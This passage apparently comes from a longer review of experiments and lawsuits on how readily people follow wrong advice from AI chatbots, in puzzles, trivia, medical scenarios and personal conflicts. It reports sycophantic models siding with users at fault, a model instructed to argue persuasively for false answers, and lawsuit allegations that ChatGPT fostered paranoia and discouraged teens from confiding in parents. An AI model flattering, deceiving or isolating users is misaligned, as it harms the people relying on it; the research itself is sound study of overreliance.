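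Their second study is a better test of perceived competence. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma and then tried "AdviceAI", supposedly an experimental system. It gave some participants useful answers and others nonsense, such as telling someone whose teammates weren't pulling their weight to try daily interpretive dance and keep at least three varieties of potted plant. Both groups then returned to the dilemma and saw equally coherent advice attributed to AdviceAI.

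The trial run had a large effect on people's opinions of the advice. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated the useful system's advice at 38 and the absurd system's at −33. But the trial run made no significant difference to how far they changed their answers. The paper's coefficients give the following average shifts on the 100-point scale.

| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After selfish advice | After generous advice | Total difference |
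|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 17.6 points more selfish | 6.2 points more generous | 23.8 points |
| Absurd | 17.6 points more selfish | 11.5 points more generous | 29.1 points |

The total difference was slightly larger for the system with the bad reputation, though that could be chance. Allowing for the margin of error, a good reputation could have added at most about 5 points.

Opinions of the absurd system had risen to about 1 by the end, while those of the useful system had fallen to about 31. One sensible answer may therefore have done much to improve people's opinion of the absurd system before they decided. But opinions of the two systems still differed by 30 points, with no difference in how much the systems influenced people.

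These results fit Kumkale and colleagues' finding about prior opinions. Nearly everyone has a view on whether to keep a promise to an uncle, so people don't need to know whether the adviser is competent. They may need to know this when they ask whether two medicines are safe together. Moral dilemmas also have no agreed answers, so the study can't compare how often people followed right and wrong advice.

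### Do reasons matter more than reputation?

Because reputation made so little difference, people may have been responding to the arguments. Landes and colleagues tested this with another 663 people. AdviceAI first gave everyone useful answers, then recommended the selfish choice. Some participants saw the sensible reasons from the earlier studies, some saw only a recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and some saw absurd reasons. One absurd reason for the higher price was that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated.

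In a study by Landes and colleagues, a recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish choice, and adding good reasons made no significant difference. Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points the other way, but the researchers hadn't predicted this, so it needs to be replicated. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* also found that giving reasons didn't make advice more persuasive, in a dilemma about whether to sacrifice someone.

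Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept advice if it "seems good enough" and reject it if it is obviously wrong. People who do this are deferring to the individual answer rather than to the adviser's reputation. Rejecting obviously wrong advice would protect them from a chatbot that talked about sentient laptops, but it wouldn't have protected Ruth, because the claim that her two remedies worked differently sounded sensible.

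### How much does belief add to the advice itself?

People often follow wrong advice even when they don't think especially highly of the adviser. Based on Colombatto and colleagues' results, someone who rated ChatGPT's intelligence 25 points below average would be expected to switch in about half of disagreements, compared with about two-thirds for someone who rated it 25 points above average.

If that link is entirely causal and applies equally to right and wrong advice, raising someone's opinion of the AI from average to 25 points above average would raise the rate at which they follow wrong advice from about 57% to 65%. If the stakes and the number of errors stayed the same, the harm from wrong advice would rise by about a seventh. The true increase could be smaller, since some of the link probably reflects differences between people, and reputation had no detectable effect in Landes and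 colleagues' moral dilemmas.

People who have no view of their own and can't judge the answer could also follow more wrong advice, as the research on human speakers suggests. The experiments by Yin and colleagues make it likely that belief has at least some causal effect on how much advice people take. But no comparable experiment has measured how much more wrong advice people accept from a language model when they think it is more capable and can't judge the answer themselves, such as whether a dose is safe.

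## Do users notice when an AI's advice is bad?

Someone who overestimates a chatbot might correct that belief after a few errors, if they notice them. Three sets of experiments from 2026 suggest that people do lose trust in a chatbot if they find out afterwards which answers were right, but mostly go on trusting it as before if they don't.

### An assistant that was always wrong

Jones and colleagues asked people 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real one. People then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In most of the experiments the advisor was a language model, and the researchers had told it which answer to argue for. On the first four questions it was always right for some people, right half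 the time for others, and always wrong for the rest. On the fifth it argued against the person's first answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, they adopted the adviser's answer 95% of the time if its first four answers had all been right, 80% if two had been right, and 61% if all four had been wrong. Feedback made a difference, but most students were still persuaded by an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row.

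The second experiment was the same except that its 128 students got no feedback. The three figures were now 90%, 88% and 89%, so the adviser's record made no difference.

In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. To make the adviser's job harder, they now used as the fifth question the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the adviser, while others saw only a one-line hint with an answer but no reasons. The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer.

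| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

All eight figures measure how often people followed wrong advice. People who had learned that the adviser was reliable followed its first mistake about three times as often as people who had learned that it was unreliable. Without feedback, people followed the always-wrong adviser slightly more often than the always-right one, though that difference could be chance.

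This is some of the most direct evidence that a language model's wrong advice has more influence when people believe the model is competent, because the researchers varied the model's record and then gave everyone the same kind of bad advice. In the first experiment, too, when the adviser's final answer was wrong, people who were unsure of their own answers followed it more often after a perfect record (96% of the time) than after a mixed one (71%), though each group had only about two dozen people.

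Students who got feedback may have rejected the always-wrong adviser's advice partly because they suspected it was meant to mislead them, and not only because they thought it was incompetent. They liked the adviser less, and thought it about as likely that someone had told it to mislead them as that it was making honest mistakes.

### Noticing errors without losing trust

People who got no feedback noticed some of the errors. In the third experiment's first four conversations, they switched to the adviser's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet by the fifth question, those who had heard only wrong answers were no more resistant to the adviser's advice than those who had heard only right ones. Students in the second experiment also rated the always-wrong adviser as making more errors than the always-right one, but they followed both equally.

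Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. That seems reasonable. If a chatbot disagrees with you about physics and nobody says who is right, the disagreement is weak evidence that the chatbot is unreliable, particularly if you expected it to know more than you do.

People started out with a high opinion of the AI. In the fourth experiment, 263 adults got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, with feedback after every question. On the first question, before any feedback, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for the human. Overall, people's final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human's 65%, including questions on which they had agreed from the start.

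By the last question, people switched to the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. The 90% was up from 83%, a rise small enough to be chance. A comparison that adjusted for how often the advice was true did find a rise, from 74% to 90%, but the researchers hadn't planned it in advance. Overall, the evidence that people lost trust after seeing errors was clearer than the evidence that they gained it after seeing successes.

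A good record barely helped the human advisers, whose figures on the last question were 51% and 45%. They weren't experts, and they had to defend the answers the researchers assigned, whether or not they believed those answers. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One argued, for example, that helium "makes it defy gravity". The experiment therefore compares an AI with poorly prepared strangers, and we can't assume that people would also prefer an AI's advice to a doctor's.

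A good record raised an adviser's influence whether it gave a bare hint or held a conversation, so people don't need to build a relationship with an adviser to learn that its answers are worth following. Conversation was more persuasive than hints overall (42% against 17% on the last question), but it also seems to have given people a chance to find weaknesses in a false claim. Without feedback, people who saw only hints followed true ones no more often than false ones during the first four questions.

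The researchers also found that when the AI's first message flattered the person, the odds that the person ended up agreeing were about two and a half times as high, even after allowing for how the person had opened the conversation. The researchers didn't randomly assign the flattery, so it may not have caused the agreement. Flattery also can't be essential, because people readily followed GPT-5's advice even though it flattered them in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

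People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more difficult to persuade. Those who said they knew more about the subject were not.

### Giving up "I don't know"

A user who can't tell whether an answer is right can still decline to act on it. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether people do this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Their six film questions were about visual details, such as what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, because language models were likely to invent the answers. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

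In the first experiment, people without access to the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

In later experiments, some people could win or lose ten cents on each answer, while declining to answer cost nothing. The table gives the results of the third study. The last column is 100% minus the first two.

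| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

People who could use the AI attempted many more questions but got fewer right, so the AI replaced right answers with wrong ones as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. Over six questions, the paid participants without the AI would have lost about 3 cents on average, and those with it about 36 cents.

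They also felt much more confident with the AI. In the study that measured confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. Paid participants gave ratings of 38 and 74.

Paying people for accuracy made them consult the AI slightly less, but it also made them more willing to reject its answers. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question. Payment still doubled the share of right answers, from 7% to 14%, and raised the share of questions people declined to answer from 1% to 7%. Without the AI, people in that experiment got 27% right whether or not they were paid. People could evidently resist some of the bad advice when they had a reason to, but they did much worse than if they had never seen it.

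Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because its advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects has some reason to accept an answer about a film, and nothing in the experiment indicated that these questions were unusual. The results show how much harm misplaced trust can do, but they don't show that people were foolish to trust the AI. They also don't show whether people can tell good advice from bad, because almost none of the advice was right.

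### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people a mix of right and wrong advice on seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In three experiments with 1,372 people, most participants could ask a chatbot for help with puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time.

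People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. Both of those figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat. Average confidence was 77% with a chatbot and 65% without, and it wasn't significantly lower among chatbot users who happened to get more wrong answers.

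Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They inferred the lack of scrutiny from people's answers, but someone can think hard about a trick puzzle and still get it wrong. The researchers also didn't collect a first answer before people opened the chat, so the 79.8% includes people who would have given the tempting answer anyway.

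The accuracy figures give a better estimate of the damage than the follow rate. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but people opened the chat on only 52.8% of the puzzles it got wrong. If the chatbot affected only those who opened it, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 / 52.8). That is a serious effect, but only about a third of the follow rate. Because right advice raised accuracy by 25 points, people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved slightly more puzzles overall (about 51%) than people with none.

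People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its bad advice. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a trust questionnaire had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer, which would raise a follow rate of 80% to about 93%. They also opened the chat more often. As with the link between rating ChatGPT as intelligent and taking its advice, this doesn't show that trust was the cause, especially as participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers.

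### How well did people tell good advice from bad?

The table compares how often people followed right and wrong advice. The figures for the two-answer questions come from Jones and colleagues, and those for the puzzles come from Shaw and Nave. Discrimination is in percentage points.

| Situation | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-answer questions, first conversation with an AI | 82% | 60% | 22 |
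| Two-answer questions, last conversation with an AI | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Last conversation with GPT-5 only | 78% | 63% | 15 |
| Last conversation with another participant | 65% | 33% | 32 |
| Puzzles, first experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 13 |
| Puzzles, second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 6 |
| Puzzles, second experiment, 30 seconds each | 67.4% | 72.3% | −5 |
| Puzzles, third experiment, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 8 |
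| Puzzles, third experiment, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 35 |

The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because those for the two-answer questions include only people who had first disagreed with the adviser, while those for the puzzles include everyone who opened the chat. But people were usually poor at telling good AI advice from bad, and they followed most of the wrong advice in every row except the one for human advisers.

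The drop from 22 points to 3 between the first and last conversations doesn't mean that people got worse with practice, because in two of the three experiments behind the second row, the last question was the one they felt least sure about. In a statistical model of all the results, discrimination was about 1 point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. People's own judgement therefore protects them least on the questions they most need help with. Confidence is also a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

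The best result with an AI came when Shaw and Nave paid people 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery and told them straight after each puzzle whether they had solved it. People followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers and slightly more of its right ones, so they were better off however much harm a mistake does. They seem to have worked harder on the puzzles, because they also did much better on one that they had to solve alone (64% against 42%). If feedback had only made them more suspicious of the chatbot, they would have followed fewer of its right answers too.

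That experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The film experiments show that money alone can help a little. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback alone made people trust a bad adviser less, even though nobody earned anything for being right. But extra effort helps only if people can work out the answer. Ruth could have thought for an hour about whether her two cold remedies worked differently and still not known.

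### Would people do better outside the laboratory?

All three research teams used questions that people were likely to get wrong. Students got only about half of the two-answer questions right, no better than guessing, and the puzzles are designed to mislead. People would presumably catch more errors on ordinary questions, but they have less reason to ask a chatbot about things they already know. And when Jones and colleagues chose questions that students had answered correctly and confidently, conversations still led 42% of them to abandon the right answer.

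The low stakes may matter more, because people would presumably take more care over a medicine. They can also check the advice, as Daniel did when he spotted the error by looking at a box. But Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up and excluded those who admitted doing so, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other aids. Both teams therefore measured whether people can spot an error from the answer alone.

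Another fair objection is that real chatbots aren't usually trying to mislead anyone, whereas Jones and colleagues instructed theirs to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. An ordinary chatbot might back down when a user challenges a mistake, which would make a large difference. In these experiments, people who disagreed with the model adopted its answer 71% of the time when it held its position, but only 8% of the time when it backed down. It backed down in 4% of conversations, nearly always when it had been defending a false answer. The film experiments are less open to this objection, because the wrong answers were genuine errors by a model trying to answer the question.

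The hardest objection to answer is that chatbots are right much more often than the ones in these experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were often right about five of the six questions even in the film set. High initial trust may be reasonable when most answers deserve it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often people are harmed, and more about what happens when the advice is wrong.

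### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People who work with reliable machines tend to stop checking them. Psychologists call this automation bias, and *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition of it as using a machine's output instead of looking for information and thinking about it carefully. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't mention it. A chatbot could cause an error of omission by recommending a medicine without mentioning a dangerous interaction.

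According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are multitasking and when they are at the end of a shift. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when a system was less reliable, though they still missed more than people who did the job by hand. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs.

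Users miss bad advice partly because their attention fades. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews evidence that people get worse at watching for rare, unpredictable events when they have to do it for hours. But *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people also often underestimate imperfect systems, perhaps because they expected them to be flawless. Someone who has seen a chatbot make one silly mistake may ignore its good advice.

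Rare errors are also hard to learn from. If an adviser is right 95% of the time and its errors are random, a person who asks 20 questions has a 36% chance of getting no wrong answers (0.95^20). At 99% accuracy, the chance is 82%. Many users will therefore have no bad experience to learn from, even if they find out whether every answer was right. The students who got feedback had a much easier task, because their adviser had been wrong all four times.

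Outside an experiment, feedback may also come late or not at all. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice can take a long time to appear and usually have several possible causes. If Ruth had taken both remedies for one day and felt fine, she would probably have concluded that the chatbot was right.

A more reliable chatbot can do less harm in total even if users catch fewer of its errors. Suppose one adviser is wrong 40 times in 100 and people follow half of its wrong answers, while another is wrong once in 100 and people never notice. People then follow 20 wrong answers from the first adviser and one from the second. The second does more harm only if people bring it questions on which a mistake is, on average, more than 20 times as harmful.

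## What happens when people take AI advice about their health and personal lives?

In the experiments with puzzles and film questions, a mistake cost people a few cents at most. Studies of medical and personal advice come closer to decisions that can hurt someone, but researchers can't ethically let people act on advice they know is dangerous. Instead, they have asked participants to imagine being patients, or let them discuss real problems with a chatbot while a second program filtered out harmful replies.

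### Rating medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether ordinary people can tell a good medical answer from a poor one. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients' questions, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and GPT-3 said it might. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each AI answer, and the researchers classed 56% of them as high accuracy and 44% as low.

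About 300 people took part in three experiments. In the first, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time, no better than chance. In the second, 96 people imagined they were the patient and rated answers without knowing who had written them.

| Rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
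| Judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

People were about as willing to follow the AI's low-accuracy answers as its high-accuracy ones or the doctors' answers. The small differences between the three could be due to chance.

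The comparison with doctors favors the AI more than it appears to. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out that the doctors volunteered their answers on the website, probably aiming to be useful rather than thorough. Some of these answers contained typing errors, and people found them harder to understand.

An answer could also be labeled "low accuracy" without any physician marking it "no", if three of the four marked it "maybe". Those four knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians, who didn't know, rated the AI's answers about as accurate as the doctors'. Some "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been reasonable, which would make people's willingness to follow them less worrying.

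In the third experiment, the researchers told 100 people that the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The label made little difference to most ratings, but people trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. The researchers found no such effect for the low-accuracy answers. If that difference is real, a credential helps good advice more than bad, as it seemed to in Sharon and colleagues' vaccination experiment. But only about 33 people saw each label, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect for the low-accuracy ones.

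### When the right answer gets lost

People can also come away from a chatbot with a wrong answer because of miscommunication. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to act out. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

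When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

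In conversation with participants, the models named a relevant condition only about 69% of the time, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the information the model needed. The person mentioned more symptoms later in just seven of those 16. Doctors are trained to ask for what a patient leaves out, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

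Participants lost at least another 34 points by leaving a relevant condition out of their final answers after the model had named it. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of their suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

When the researchers had another language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. This simulated patient also had to describe its symptoms in conversation, so having to converse doesn't fully explain why the human participants did worse.

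All of this can happen without anyone overestimating the chatbot. A person who forgets to mention a stiff neck can get false reassurance even from an excellent model. But users' belief in the model can still determine how much harm follows. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice, to seek emergency care, but the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. The second person would have stayed there longer the more they believed the model. At least one participant cited the model's manner as a reason for their choice, saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

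The researchers collected these conversations in 2024, and current models are much more capable and may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues doubt that higher test scores alone will solve the problem, because scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. Acting out a scenario also differs from being ill, because a real patient knows exactly how the headache feels but may be too frightened to describe it well.

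### Acting on advice about real problems

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to different 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed a health, career or relationship problem of their own, while a control group talked about a hobby. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, although the researchers had told everyone to treat it with caution.

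In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same. Hobby conversations also produce suggestions, such as games to try, and people may say they followed advice if they took any small step. The hobby group's rate suggests that much of the 75.6% reflects how readily people say yes to this question.

The advice was also almost all safe. A program checked every reply and replaced any that it flagged as harmful. When the researchers reviewed the flagged replies, they found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of all the model's replies. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these replies. The 75.6% follow rate therefore applies almost entirely to harmless advice, and the study did not measure how often people follow harmful advice.

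Luettgau and colleagues also looked at whether people were more careful when more was at stake. A language model rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each person's advice was. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found no clear link between the stakes and whether people followed the advice. They conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. But their best estimate was that people followed advice slightly less often when the stakes were higher, and most people brought fairly minor problems. People with the most severe problems followed the advice least often, though 62% still did.

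High stakes alone aren't a reason to follow less advice. A more serious problem increases the harm from following a wrong answer (H), but usually also the loss from rejecting a right one (B). If both double, following the advice makes sense in exactly the same cases as before. Caution becomes more valuable when H rises faster than B, as it does when a mistake can't be undone. It also becomes more valuable when the adviser makes more mistakes on serious questions.

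We can't tell from the study whether people who trusted the chatbot more followed more of its advice, because most of the ratings it tested were of the advice rather than the chatbot. People were more likely to follow advice if they said they intended to, and slightly more likely if it surprised them. Ratings of how safe, specific or valuable the advice was didn't help predict whether people followed it. They might have if the analysis had left out people's intentions, since someone who thinks advice is safe presumably also intends to follow it. People with more experience of chatbots followed more advice, perhaps because they had a better opinion of chatbots or were better at getting useful answers.

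Following the advice did little to improve people's well-being. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about a hobby, and two to three weeks later there was no difference. People who followed the advice did feel better than people who didn't, but this was also true of people who were given advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change both act on suggestions and feel better anyway. In every group, about 6% to 8% of people developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, so the advice doesn't seem to have harmed a minority either.

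### Personalised advice and repeated use

When GPT-4o had personal details about users, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. One likely reason is that the advice suited them better, in which case it made sense for more of them to follow it.

The five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues found a different pattern. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information. After the first conversation about relationships, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the third group. On that day the first chatbot had no earlier conversations to use, only instructions to personalise, so the instructions themselves may have put people off.

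As the chatbot came to seem more competent over the five days, people in all three groups became more willing to take its advice. The experiment can't show that one change caused the other. People's opinion of the chatbot's competence rose even though nobody told them whether its advice was good.

On the last day, participants had to think of new uses for a household object, and an AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. The researchers led participants to believe that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. The personalised groups accepted no more impossible suggestions than the others. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, which would mean they were better at telling the two kinds apart, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Everyone did this task after five days of conversations, so we can't tell whether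 repeated use itself had made people accept more impossible suggestions.

By then, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. They had also become less comfortable asking people, except in the group with questionnaire profiles. That could make the chatbot's errors more harmful, because other people can catch mistakes, as colleagues may have done for the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's experiment.

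### Advice that flatters

Users may trust a chatbot more for giving bad advice, if that advice is what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In 51% of the cases where the forum had decided the poster was at fault, the models said the poster wasn't.

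The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, people imagined being the person at fault in one of these stories and read an AI reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the second, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the flattering AI, on scales from 1 to 7.

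| Rating | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People who got the flattering replies rated them higher, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. They were also less inclined to apologise or change their behaviour, possibly in part because the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often.

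A person in this position can't easily learn from the chatbot's mistakes, because each one feels like support. Someone who gives up on a friendship after such a conversation may never hear the friend's side. Trust that grows this way could give the next piece of bad advice more influence, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test that, since they measured trust only after the advice.

Neither experiment had a group that received no advice, so some of the difference may come from the other chatbot persuading people they were wrong, rather than from the flattery persuading them they were right. With the real conflicts, nobody knew who had been at fault, so being less willing to apologise wasn't always a mistake. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues also found that people followed more advice when the model flattered them, though a broader measure of sycophancy had no clear link to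 how much advice they followed.

### Injuries and lawsuits

In 2025, the physician Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues described a 60-year-old man who came to hospital believing his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read that table salt was bad for him and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced it with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and hallucinations, as it did in him. The doctors couldn't see his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning.

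The man had studied nutrition at college and was experimenting on himself, so he may have been relying on his own judgement as much as on ChatGPT.

Many other reported injuries are unproven allegations in lawsuits. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, under their consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents, friends or the authorities about personal matters.

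*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' central claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders, and will keep working with experts to add more, though no system can be perfect. It also said it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. According to the company, teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and nearly nine in ten of them use it for things like learning and information.

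The states are in effect arguing that trust made bad advice more harmful. But a court could rule on whether OpenAI misled the public about safety without deciding what any particular user believed. Chat logs, where they exist, can show what ChatGPT wrote and sometimes what the user planned to do next, but they are less useful for explaining why the user planned to do it. A person may follow dangerous advice because they think the chatbot is an expert, because it agrees with something they already wanted to do, or because they are ill and have nobody else to talk to. Even if a user wrote "I trust you more than my doctor", we wouldn't know what they would have done if they had trusted the chatbot less.

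Injury cases are also a biased sample. We hear about the person who took the advice, but not about others who may have received the same advice and ignored it, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often people follow such advice. And if someone dies after ignoring a chatbot's correct advice to call an ambulance, their family has little reason to sue the chatbot's maker. Court records will therefore contain many more examples of too much trust than of too little, whichever is more common.

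### Good advice that people reject

Ignoring a chatbot's advice harms people only if the advice would have helped them. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, to compare replies to posts on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. These raters did not know who had written each reply, and they ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the forum's top-voted human replies. The gap was wider when they considered long-term benefit.

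By that standard, someone who dismisses AI advice on everyday problems is often turning down good advice. But the raters predicted benefits rather than observing them, and the people in Luettgau and colleagues' study were no better off after a few weeks. Rejecting good advice about procrastination may do almost no harm, while rejecting good advice about a brain haemorrhage could be fatal.

Clear cases of distrust causing such a loss are hard to find. Participants in the medical scenarios left out many correct suggestions, but they may have missed, misunderstood or forgotten them rather than disbelieved them. Bean and colleagues mention dislike of technology as a possible reason but didn't test it. One participant seemed suspicious and withheld some information to check whether the model's suggestions fitted it. This is a sensible way to test an adviser, but it could also lead to a worse answer.

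In Shekar and colleagues' third experiment, people trusted accurate AI answers somewhat less when they knew that an AI had written them, but they weren't clearly less willing to follow the advice. A low opinion of the source can therefore reduce trust in good advice without clearly changing whether people intend to act on it. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, people were less willing to take the personalised chatbots' advice after the first conversation. They may have been right to hesitate, because relationship advice can seldom be checked against a correct answer.

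## Does a human-like manner make bad advice more convincing?

Ruth's chatbot could have given her the wrong answer about paracetamol in different styles. A plain version might write only that the two products work differently and that a full dose of each is safe. A friendlier version might introduce itself as Maya and sympathise about her cold before making the same false claim. Ruth may find the claim easier to accept from Maya, though it is no more likely to be true.

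### Cues, framing and belief in a mind

Anthropomorphism is the tendency to attribute human qualities to things that aren't human. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish it from anthropomorphic design, in which developers give a system human-like features. Developers can add these features without convincing anyone that the system is human-like, and users can see a mind in a system that has hardly any of them. Other people's descriptions also matter, such as when a company calls its product "your AI therapist", whatever the product is like to use.

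Human-like cues, such as a name, a voice, the word "I" or small talk, can affect users in different ways. Expressing sympathy about a user's cold makes a chatbot seem caring. Referring back to something the user wrote earlier makes it seem competent, and does take some competence. Showing a reply letter by letter, as if someone were typing it, does neither, though it may make the chatbot seem less like a machine.

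The effect of a chatbot's description depends on its wording. "Therapist" implies both training and concern, while "companion" implies mainly concern. But impressions of training and concern are hard to separate, since people who were told that a mental-health chatbot was caring also thought better of its advice.

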